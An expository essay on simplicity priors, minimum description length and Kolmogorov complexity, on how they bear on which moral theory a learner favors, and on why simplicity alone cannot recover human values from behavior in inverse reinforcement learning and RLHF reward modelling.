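# Simplicity priors and which moral theories a learned representation tends to favor

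## What simplicity means for a learner, and what the moral theories say

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives shorter hypotheses more weight before any data come in. Statisticians and computer scientists use such priors because several rules usually fit the same observations but predict different things about the next one. Moral judgments, too, usually fit more than one rule. A person or program that learns right and wrong from examples has to generalize to new cases, and a preference for short rules could favor one moral theory (a general account of what makes acts right or wrong) over others.

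Suppose a learner receives a list of verdicts: pulling a drowning child out of a pond is right, emptying a neighbor's bank account to pay for a holiday is wrong, giving blood is right, and poisoning a rival is wrong. One rule that fits the list is that right acts leave people better off on balance. Another is that wrong acts violate somebody's rights, and a third is that right acts are the ones a kind and honest person would do. The learner then gets a new case called Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) treats as a standard example. Five of a surgeon's patients will die without new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all. May the surgeon kill the sixth to save the five? The first rule permits the killing, at least if it has no further effects, and the second forbids it. The list doesn't determine which of these rules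 to apply, so the verdict will depend partly on the learner.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to state it in a fixed language. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print a string that repeats 0001 over and over, but a program that prints a string of coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the string itself.

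Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity a formal definition. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs x. A rule that assigns a verdict to every case is a function, so its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so people who apply the idea use more limited languages in which they can find the shortest description.

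The simplicity prior then gives each hypothesis h the weight 2 to the power of minus K(h), so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this choice because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more. In a made-up example, the welfare rule takes 100 bits to state and the rights rule takes 110. Both fit the verdicts perfectly, so the data don't change the prior odds, which are 2 to the power of 10, or about a thousand to one, in favor of the welfare rule.

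Program lengths depend on the language, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x, the complexity of x in A and its complexity in B differ by at most c. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Any B program runs in A when prefixed with this interpreter, which adds the same length whatever x is. An interpreter for A written in B gives the bound in the other direction.

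The constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can outweigh everything else for short strings. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as pathological, the equivalent of wiring one long number into the hardware, and propose to count a machine as natural if a short interpreter for it exists on an agreed reference machine. But they concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine. Grünwald notes that in practice, with small samples, the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

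In the made-up example, a language with a ready-made term for "using someone merely as a means" might shorten the rights rule by 20 bits, which would change the odds to a thousand to one in its favor. Moral theories, at least as philosophers usually state them, are only a sentence or a paragraph long, so a theorem that holds only up to a constant is especially unhelpful for comparing them.

### When no rule fits perfectly

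Real verdicts are messy, so a short rule will usually get some of them wrong. The minimum description length principle (MDL) handles this by choosing the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. This sum is the length of a two-part code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as a message between two people who both already have the list of cases. The sender transmits a rule, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the exact verdicts.

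Suppose a short rule gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts right. Specifying the ten exceptions takes about 78 bits, so MDL selects a longer rule that gets all 1,000 right only if stating it takes fewer than 78 additional bits. With 10,000 verdicts and the same one percent of exceptions, that limit rises to roughly 800 bits. MDL therefore allows more complexity as the data grow, rather than always favoring the simpler rule, so the moral theory it selects can change between a hundred examples and a million.

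If a hypothesis H gives probabilities instead of definite verdicts, the second term becomes minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that H assigns to the data. The first term is likewise minus the base-2 logarithm of H's prior probability, because a code for hypotheses amounts to a prior that gives shorter codes to more probable ones. Minimizing the total then means picking the hypothesis that is most probable given the data. Shaw and colleagues stress that this leaves a lot of freedom, since whoever picks the prior also picks the learner's bias.

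### Why a learner cannot do without a bias

The classical no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, meaning learning from labeled examples, shows what a learner would lose without such a preference. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) presents a version with finitely many cases and labels, in which every possible way of labeling the cases is equally likely. Every algorithm, on every training set, then has the same expected error on the cases it has not seen. With two labels, that error is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip.

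For any labeling that agrees with all the training verdicts and marks Transplant as right, exactly one other labeling agrees with it on every other case and marks Transplant as wrong. A uniform prior gives the two equal weight, so the training verdicts carry no information about Transplant. Lattimore and Hutter show how odd this prior is by noting that, after a thousand years of blue skies, it would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

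A simplicity prior escapes the theorem by dropping the uniform assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that a uniform prior is in effect a bet on noise, because at most about one string in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. The real datasets they examined compress well, and they argue that neural networks lean toward simple functions as well. So the theorem is correct, but it describes a world unlike the one in which learners operate. (A different no-free-lunch result, about inferring preferences from behavior, does not yield to a simplicity prior in this way.)

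How much does the escape buy? Lattimore and Hutter prove that under a close relative of the simplicity prior some algorithm does better than chance, and they call their own result "extremely weak". It guarantees no particular margin, and it assumes that the learner has already seen all but a fixed number of the cases. Doing well takes good training data too, as they show with a small example. Take the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and label each by its first bit. Show a learner only the first eight, all of which have the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and it is wrong about every one of the other eight. If coin tosses had picked the training strings, the simplest rule would very likely have been the correct one. (With strings this short the choice of machine still matters; the authors expect the quirk to vanish for larger sets.)

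Everyday moral verdicts resemble those first eight strings. They come mostly from situations where the theories agree, and a learner trained only on them may learn a rule cruder than any of the theories, such as "acts that people complain about are wrong".

### Four views of right and wrong

The moral theories agree in ordinary cases but disagree about Transplant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the ordinary example of someone who needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist that it is charitable or benevolent.

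Classic utilitarianism, the view of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally, than any other act open to the agent. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on its consequences. If the surgeon's act really has no other effects, the theory implies that the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient.

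Deontology judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. In its familiar versions, some choices are wrong however good their results, such as a surgeon killing one patient to save others. Yet many deontologists would let a bystander turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto one, because in their view redirecting an existing threat differs from creating a new one. The rule they follow is therefore more complex than "never cause a death".

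Virtue ethics treats virtues of character, such as honesty and benevolence, as basic. In Linda Zagzebski's version, a wrong act is one that a person with practical wisdom characteristically would not do. Practical wisdom here means an understanding, gained largely through experience, of what matters in a given situation. Such a person would presumably refuse to kill the patient, but only someone who already knows what wise people are like could get that answer from the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has yet published a detailed specification of practical wisdom.

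Particularists deny that morality rests on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles as "at best crutches" for a morally sensitive person. The main argument is that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. A particularist would look at everything about the surgeon's situation before judging, and would not expect the same judgment to hold at another hospital.

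Of the four, particularism is the hardest to relate to simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes one form of it, which holds that no finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. This resembles the claim that moral verdicts can't be compressed, but the two claims differ because a program could reproduce the verdicts without explaining any of them. Opponents reply that people could not become reliably good at judging new cases unless a finite number of features mattered in regular ways.

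Changing verdicts do not settle the dispute, because a simple rule can produce them. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* describes someone who condemns a broken promise, approves of it on learning that breaking it saved a life, and condemns it again on learning that many more people died as a result. A rule as short as "count the lives" would reproduce every step.

### Learned representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a description of the Transplant case, into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes its output from the last of them. In a trained network, these lists are the learned representation of the input, and no moral theory is stored as a sentence. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the map from an input to its representation the encoder. Two networks could give the same verdict on every training case but have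 different representations. One might encode how many people end up better off, and the other whether anyone is deliberately harmed. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained on the representation to test what information can be read from it.

Simplicity can describe a network's weights or its representation. The weights, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, are simple if they have a short code. The representation is compressed if it keeps little information about the input. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier construction in which an encoder memorizes the training answers and still looks compressed by the usual measure, so a compressed representation is weak evidence that the network found a simple rule. They do prove a link between the two kinds of simplicity: a short code for the weights limits how much the encoder itself can depend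 on the particular training set.

### Shortest, easiest to learn, true

People who ask whether simplicity favors a moral theory may be asking which theory is shortest to state, which one a given learner picks up from given data, or which one is true.

Utilitarianism seems short because it fits in a sentence, but a full statement would have to spell out several separate choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic version into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, including that only actual consequences count and that the total matters rather than the average. A short statement may also give little guidance on what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market consists in but is nearly useless to an investor. Many utilitarians see their own principle similarly, as a standard that explains which acts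 are right but a poor guide to everyday decisions.

What a learner picks up depends on the examples, on which concepts it can already express concisely, and on how it searches. Work by Shaw and colleagues illustrates the effect of search. They built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand. It generalized well and their description-length objective favored it, but standard training from random starting weights failed to find solutions of that kind. A network might therefore never learn a particular moral theory, even if that theory is the shortest one available.

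Grünwald says plainly that MDL does not establish whether simple models are more likely to be true. He defends the preference for simplicity as a strategy for predicting well from small samples, even when the process behind the data is very complex. For a moral learner, predicting well means matching further verdicts from the same source. If the people who supplied the verdicts share a moral mistake, a learner that predicts their verdicts perfectly will make it too.

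## Why simplicity cannot recover values from behavior alone

A learner could avoid copying people's mistakes by working out what they are trying to achieve and then helping them achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. A program with someone's reward function could pursue their goals better than they do and act sensibly in situations they had never faced. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a full description of the behavior, so it is natural to hope that a simplicity prior would find the right one.

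Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to recover people's values from their behavior, because people make systematic mistakes. An observer who doesn't know what those mistakes are has to infer them from the same behavior that is supposed to reveal the goals.

### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

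Armstrong and Mindermann split behavior into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If the person's actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with it when p(R) = π.

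They also give the observer far more data than any real observer could have. The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. For example, a man who has smoked for forty years may love smoking, hate it, or care only about something unrelated, and for each of these preferences there is a planner that produces forty years of smoking. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function. By the theorem's second half, it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π from any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that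 no "ought" follows from an "is" without further assumptions.

An assistant that doesn't know the reward function can't guarantee low regret by playing it safe. The regret of a policy is the reward it forgoes compared with the best available policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. The proof starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Reversing the sign of this function reverses its ranking of policies. The assistant's regret under the original and its regret under the reversed version add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it.

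One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), found little new in this part and advised the authors to emphasize their result about simplicity more.

### Five explanations of the same behavior

A simplicity prior helps less with Theorem 1 than it did with the classical no-free-lunch theorem, even though Theorem 1 allows any planner, however contrived, and favoring simpler ones seems the obvious remedy. A small example shows why.

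A cashier gives Ann too much change, and a friend shows her a job application with an embarrassing mistake in it. She speaks up about the change but keeps quiet about the mistake. People who know her well would say she wanted to speak up both times but loses her nerve with friends. We call this explanation the intended pair, which consists of a reward for speaking up and a planner with a specific weakness.

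Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs directly from the policy. These degenerate pairs reproduce the behavior exactly but give no useful information about what the person wants. The first combines an indifferent planner, which outputs Ann's policy whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ann does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the greedy pair, so its reward function gives −1 to whatever Ann does and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Negating both parts of any compatible pair, including the intended one, gives another compatible pair.

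| Pair | Reward in the shop (speak / quiet) | Reward with the friend (speak / quiet) | How the planner chooses | What an assistant maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Highest reward, but keeps quiet with friends | Speak up both times |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ann's policy, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Highest reward | Speak up only in the shop |
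| Greedy, negated | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lowest reward | Speak up only with the friend |
| Intended, negated | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Lowest reward, but keeps quiet with friends | Keep quiet both times |

All five pairs in the table predict exactly what Ann does. But an assistant acting on her behalf has four possible policies in these two situations, and each is the best policy under at least one of the pairs.

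### How short the degenerate pairs are

Since program lengths depend on the language, Armstrong and Mindermann require a language that can express a few operations in short programs. These include running a planner on a reward function, turning a policy into an indifferent planner or into a reward for following it, and negating both the planner and the reward function in a pair. Combining these operations converts any compatible pair into each of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negation. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program.

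In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward function produces π. Turning π into an indifferent planner and attaching the zero reward then gives a degenerate pair, and the whole conversion adds at most c bits. The other two degenerate pairs can be constructed in the same way.

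By Proposition 8, negating both halves of a compatible pair changes its length by at most c bits in either direction, because negating twice restores the original. The intended pair and its negation are therefore nearly the same length.

The constant c should be tiny beside any program for a human being's whole behavior, since picking the highest-rewarded action takes a short loop in most programming languages and a minus sign takes even less. But even a few bits make a difference under a simplicity prior, so "within c bits" means the prior could still favor the intended pair or one of its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann give no value for c and ask only that it feel intuitively low. A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version, which used a similar constant, asked for an upper bound because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant.

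### The step that is a conjecture

Neither proposition shows that a simplicity prior would pick the wrong pair. That would require the intended pair to be noticeably longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their support for the conjecture is mostly qualitative because, they say, formally defining a reasonable pair would probably solve the whole problem.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first argues that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to give the size of this effect for that person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate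 pairs need none of this detail, because under the first two the person never makes a mistake, and under the negated pair the person makes the same maximal mistake every time.

The detail also doesn't seem to be in the policy, because people who see the same behavior disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle in decision theory, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument. A pair that takes a side on such questions contains information about whoever drew it up. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behavior, and haven't found one.

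The same reviewer first called the corresponding step in the submitted version a strong assumption without justification, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length need not penalize the greedy pair. Its planner seems slow because it has to run π once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that can read the reward function's code can detect this case and run π only once. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

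### Reading a moral theory off behavior

The result also matters to anyone who wants to know which moral theory a person lives by. Under the indifferent planner, Ann follows a rule for each situation and has no goals. Under the greedy planner, she is a maximizer, and under the negated pair, she gets the worst available result every time. These descriptions are cruder than any theory a philosopher would defend, but more serious theories have the same problem.

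A surgeon who refuses to kill the healthy patient in Transplant may be obeying a rule against killing. She may instead be maximizing a total in which one killing counts for more than five deaths, in which case the refusal belongs to the reward function. Or she may want as many people as possible to live, and refuse because years of training make her recoil from harming a patient. The refusal then belongs to the planner and is a mistake by her own standards. All three explanations fit everything she does, but an assistant who adopted her goals would kill the patient to save the five only under the third.

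Asking a person about her motives may help, but her answers are also behavior, so an observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own motives. Such assumptions are usually reasonable, but they don't come from the data.

The theorem doesn't affect a learner that only has to extend a list of verdicts, because it can predict what the surgeon will do or say without separating her goals from her mistakes. The learner must separate them when it is supposed to do better than she does.

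### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Critics have objected that the argument would also show that simplicity is no help in finding the laws of nature, which few people believe. Suppose physicists had a complete record E of everything that ever happens and wanted to split it into initial conditions and laws. One degenerate split has empty initial conditions and the single law "E happens". Another puts all of E into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest description of E, so both are nearly as short as the best split.

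The critics also dispute the conjecture, arguing that the intended pair could be enormously long and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior, since that behavior comes from a huge and messy brain. The shortest indifferent planner would then have to contain the intended pair, run it, and wrap the result, so the intended pair would be shorter by the length of the wrapping code. The critics add that the extra information about biases does not make the intended pair longer. A program can show how its output came about, which the output alone does not, and still be the shortest description of that output.

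This is a good objection, and it shows that the conjecture depends on how the shortest program for π is organized. The intended pair is at least roughly as long as that program plus whatever it takes to specify the biases given the program. If the program works by running a planner on a reward function, specifying the biases adds almost no length. If it is organized in some other way, specifying them could add a great deal. So the disagreement is about the most compact description of a human being. Nobody has such a description, but it would be surprising if it split in two exactly where people draw the line between a goal and a mistake.

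Physics also differs from psychology in the evidence available for choosing a split. Prediction doesn't require a split in either field, because all the compatible pairs make the same predictions. The split matters when someone asks what would have happened under other conditions. Under the law "E happens", for example, nobody would have launched a missile even if the nuclear codes had appeared on the internet, because changing the conditions changes nothing. The critics are therefore right that a bad split would ruin part of physics too. But the history of the universe shows the same laws operating on a vast number of different states, and physicists can set up new ones in a laboratory, while someone who watches Ann sees her planner applied to only one reward function. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between ascribing preferences to people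 to predict them and ascribing preferences to satisfy them. A pair that works well for prediction can be disastrous for satisfying people's preferences.

Banning the three degenerate pairs would take only a couple of bits. Near-copies would then take their place, such as a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. Each further ban adds more bits, and someone who kept going would end up specifying the intended pair by hand.

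The reversed pair is harder to rule out. Critics correctly point out that every theory has an equivalent with a double negation, and that nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in general. A physicist can use either version and get the same answers, but Ann's assistant has to choose between speaking up both times and keeping quiet both times, and that choice depends on which version it uses.

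Theorem 1 and the two propositions still hold, but the claim that a simplicity prior would rank a wrong pair first is unproven. If the critics' hypothesis is right, the intended pair comes first, but its lead may be only a few bits, with many rivals close behind. If about a thousand rivals are each ten bits longer than the intended pair, together they hold about half the probability.

### Assumptions that can break the tie

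People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

One kind of normative assumption concerns what goes on inside a person's head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same behavior. An observer who could see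 Alice's reasoning could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would need further assumptions to identify which part of her brain represents "chance of winning".

Vanessa Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* disputes the pessimistic conclusion and proposes a way to infer a utility function, which plays the role of the reward function, from behavior. To score a candidate utility function, Kosoy's method takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well on it as the observed policy, then subtracts the length of the candidate. "Win at chess" scores well as an explanation of a strong player because it is a short description, while a program that plays that well must be fairly long. "Do whatever this player does" is about as long as the policy itself, so the subtraction leaves it with almost no score. A utility function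 that is always zero also fails, because every policy does equally well on it, including the simplest.

The method even handles the minus sign. A strong player is terrible at losing, so a trivial program could lose at least as well, and "lose at chess" gets a low score. But this works only because the method assumes the agent is competent. That assumption is also normative, though mild, and it would count against the intended reading of Ann, who doesn't do very well by her own standards.

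The proposal is unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two utility functions, the two must agree locally up to a change of scale. After a reader's question, she accepted that this is false as stated, because one can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes. Another reader noted that a program that searches every possibility can be very short, so an excellent optimizer might get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version to count computing time. She notes that the inference presumably becomes exact only for an agent that is already optimal and therefore doesn't need an assistant.

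Even if the planner is fixed in advance, several reward functions can still fit the same behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this for three standard planners. The first maximizes reward perfectly, the second (Boltzmann-rational) picks better actions more often than worse ones, and the third trades reward against keeping its behavior as random as possible. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward function is used in the environment where it was learned, but the function is not guaranteed to work elsewhere. For example, someone who walks home along the river every evening may like the river or may just want to get home, and these motives could lead to different routes if a shorter road opened.

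Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner's bias, toward simplicity or anything else, doesn't remove this ambiguity. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior, the learner gets the same data and makes the same guess in both cases. That guess can be right for both only if the difference between them never mattered. The theorem is about succeeding for every possible reward function, so a simplicity bias might still do well on average if people's real goals were simple, but we would need independent grounds for thinking they are.

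Assuming a particular planner also causes problems, because the assumed planner will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error about how quickly a person discounts future rewards can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, but much research suggests they don't.

### What preference learning assumes in practice

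*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning and the main methods for training chatbots on human feedback both assume that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well. The best known of these chatbot training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high scores.

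The step from comparisons to scores needs a planner, and the usual one is noisy rationality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the standard formula. If answer a has utility u(a) for a person and answer b has utility u(b), the probability that the person prefers a is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

When the two answers have equal utility, the person is equally likely to choose either. The person chooses the better answer 73 percent of the time when its utility is one unit higher, and 95 percent of the time when it is three units higher.

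This formula assumes that people choose what is better for them more often than not, which determines the sign of the reward function. It also assumes that their mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise and are random, so they cancel out over many choices. Under these assumptions, a reward of zero would predict random choices and a reversed reward function would predict the wrong ones, so neither can explain consistent behavior.

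The greedy pair does much better. Suppose Ann keeps quiet about her friends' mistakes nine times out of ten. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that keeping quiet is worth about 2.2 units more to her than speaking up, since the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. It has counted her loss of nerve as a value. It will likewise attribute a strong preference for not killing to the surgeon who recoils every time, whatever the reason for her refusal. Such a learner always treats a consistent reluctance as a value rather than a bias. This favors whatever people habitually do rather than deontology as such, because the learner would also conclude that a person who consistently counted lives valued lives.

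### When people disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons, and the data do not show who made which one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's judgments but is missing from the data. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that assumes noisy rationality ranks the alternatives as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by each alternative's average probability of winning a comparison with the others.

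A model fitted to people's comparisons can rank answers very differently from average utility, because the comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 40 percent prefer B to A by 10 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. But if everybody reports their preference without error, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The fitted model then puts A ahead by the logarithm of 60/40, which is about 0.4 units, and training pushes the chatbot toward A.

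Noise in people's choices would help here. If people chose according to the formula, the first group would pick A only 73 percent of the time, and the second group would almost never pick it. A would then win about 44 percent of all comparisons, and the model would choose B. When people are more consistent than the formula predicts, their choices no longer show how strong their preferences are.

When there are more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the same two groups also consider an answer C, which everybody likes less than B. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 percent. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A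 and B.

A Borda count adds up wins regardless of their size, so a reward model fitted to a crowd of utilitarians would not combine their interests in a utilitarian way. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. The few students who need the grants lose a lot, while the others gain very little. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think maximizing average utility is always right, though, because following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

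The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when individual differences from the average follow the same bell curve for every alternative and are independent of each other. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

The paper also looks for hidden context in a real dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were, but the reward model's input didn't show which standard they had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer in 52 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25 percent for one trained on both. The paper then tests a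 model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Ranking answers by the low end of the range penalizes those that look good by one standard and bad by the other. This reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13 percent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

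## How many bits a moral theory takes

A learner that only has to predict further verdicts can ignore people's motives, but a simplicity prior still makes it favor the shortest moral theory. Many people would guess that the shortest is utilitarianism, because it has one principle instead of the many rules of common-sense morality. Minimum description length (MDL) can test this guess because it counts the bits needed to correct a theory's mistakes as well as the bits needed to state the theory.

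### An invented contest between two theories

The following example uses invented figures. Theory A is a single principle, "do whatever produces the most welfare", and takes 20 bits. Theory B consists of five rules against things like lying and stealing, and takes 80 bits. Both have to account for the same 200 yes-or-no verdicts. Theory A gets 15 wrong and theory B gets 5 wrong.

There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 cases out of 200, so listing theory B's 5 exceptions takes about 31 bits. Listing theory A's 15 exceptions takes about 74. The totals are 94 bits for A and 111 for B, so A has the shorter total description even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

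But 20 bits is just enough to pick one principle from a list of about a million, so theory A is this short only in a language that already has a word for welfare. Nick Bostrom has pointed out that philosophers can't agree on how to paraphrase happiness even in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer could use. If defining "welfare" takes another 60 bits, A's total rises to 154 and B becomes the shorter theory. B also needs definitions of "lying" and "stealing", but it remains shorter as long as these take no more than about 42 bits together.

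More data can also reverse the result. With 2,000 verdicts and the same error rates, theory A has 150 exceptions and theory B has 50, and B wins easily even if the word "welfare" adds no bits to A.

| | Theory A (theory + exceptions) | Theory B (theory + exceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 verdicts | 20 + 74 = 94 bits | 80 + 31 = 111 bits |
| 200 verdicts, "welfare" defined | 80 + 74 = 154 bits | 80 + 31 = 111 bits |
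| 2,000 verdicts | 20 + 764 = 784 bits | 80 + 333 = 413 bits |

Theory A gives the shorter total description below about 280 verdicts, because the 60 bits it saves on its statement outweigh the bits needed to encode its extra mistakes. Above that number, the other theory gives the shorter one. Philosophers who distrust moral intuitions would say that some of the 200 verdicts are themselves wrong, but MDL counts every mismatch the same way, whether the theory or the verdict is wrong.

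### Rewriting a theory as maximization

Counting principles is also a poor guide to length because most moral theories can be written as a single principle. In 1993, James Dreier described how to do this by treating whatever features of an action matter to the theory as part of the action's consequences. A ban on breaking promises then becomes the view that a broken promise is a bad outcome, combined with the principle that people should bring about the best outcome they can. Philosophers call this consequentializing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that it works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

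Promises show why the recipe needs a second step. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. If broken promises are simply bad outcomes, Abe should break his, because two broken promises are worse than one, but common-sense morality forbids that. Giving Abe's promise extra weight doesn't help, as Baumann explains in *Going Algorithmic*, because Bert could face the same choice tomorrow, and then his promise would have to outweigh Abe's. Consequentializers therefore usually give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, in which that agent's own broken promises are especially bad. For example, Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, translates an absolute ban on lying into roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

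The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls the most general method the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. This procedure ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcomes of the available acts the theory forbids. A program for the new theory can therefore be the program for the old one plus a short wrapper that turns verdicts into a ranking. The greedy pair accounted for Ann's behavior in much the same way, by assigning reward to whatever she did.

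The rewriting also works in the other direction. A Kantian who holds that right acts show proper respect for humanity can add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure minus pain. This gives a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts. Baumann also discusses a cruder method, copying out the verdicts of a consequentialist theory as a list of dos and don'ts, one for each case. Shelly Kagan dismissed this sort of thing as a shopping list. Merging entries shortens the list a little. "Never torture for the sake of torture" can cover many cases, but the list can't include a general ban on lying, because the consequentialist theory sometimes requires a lie.

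A list of a moral theory's verdicts on each case could be enormous. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still low if the theory is short, because a program can run through the cases, apply the theory to each and print the verdicts. If a consequentialist theory and a deontological one give the same verdict in every possible case, they are the same function and have exactly the same complexity, however different their wording.

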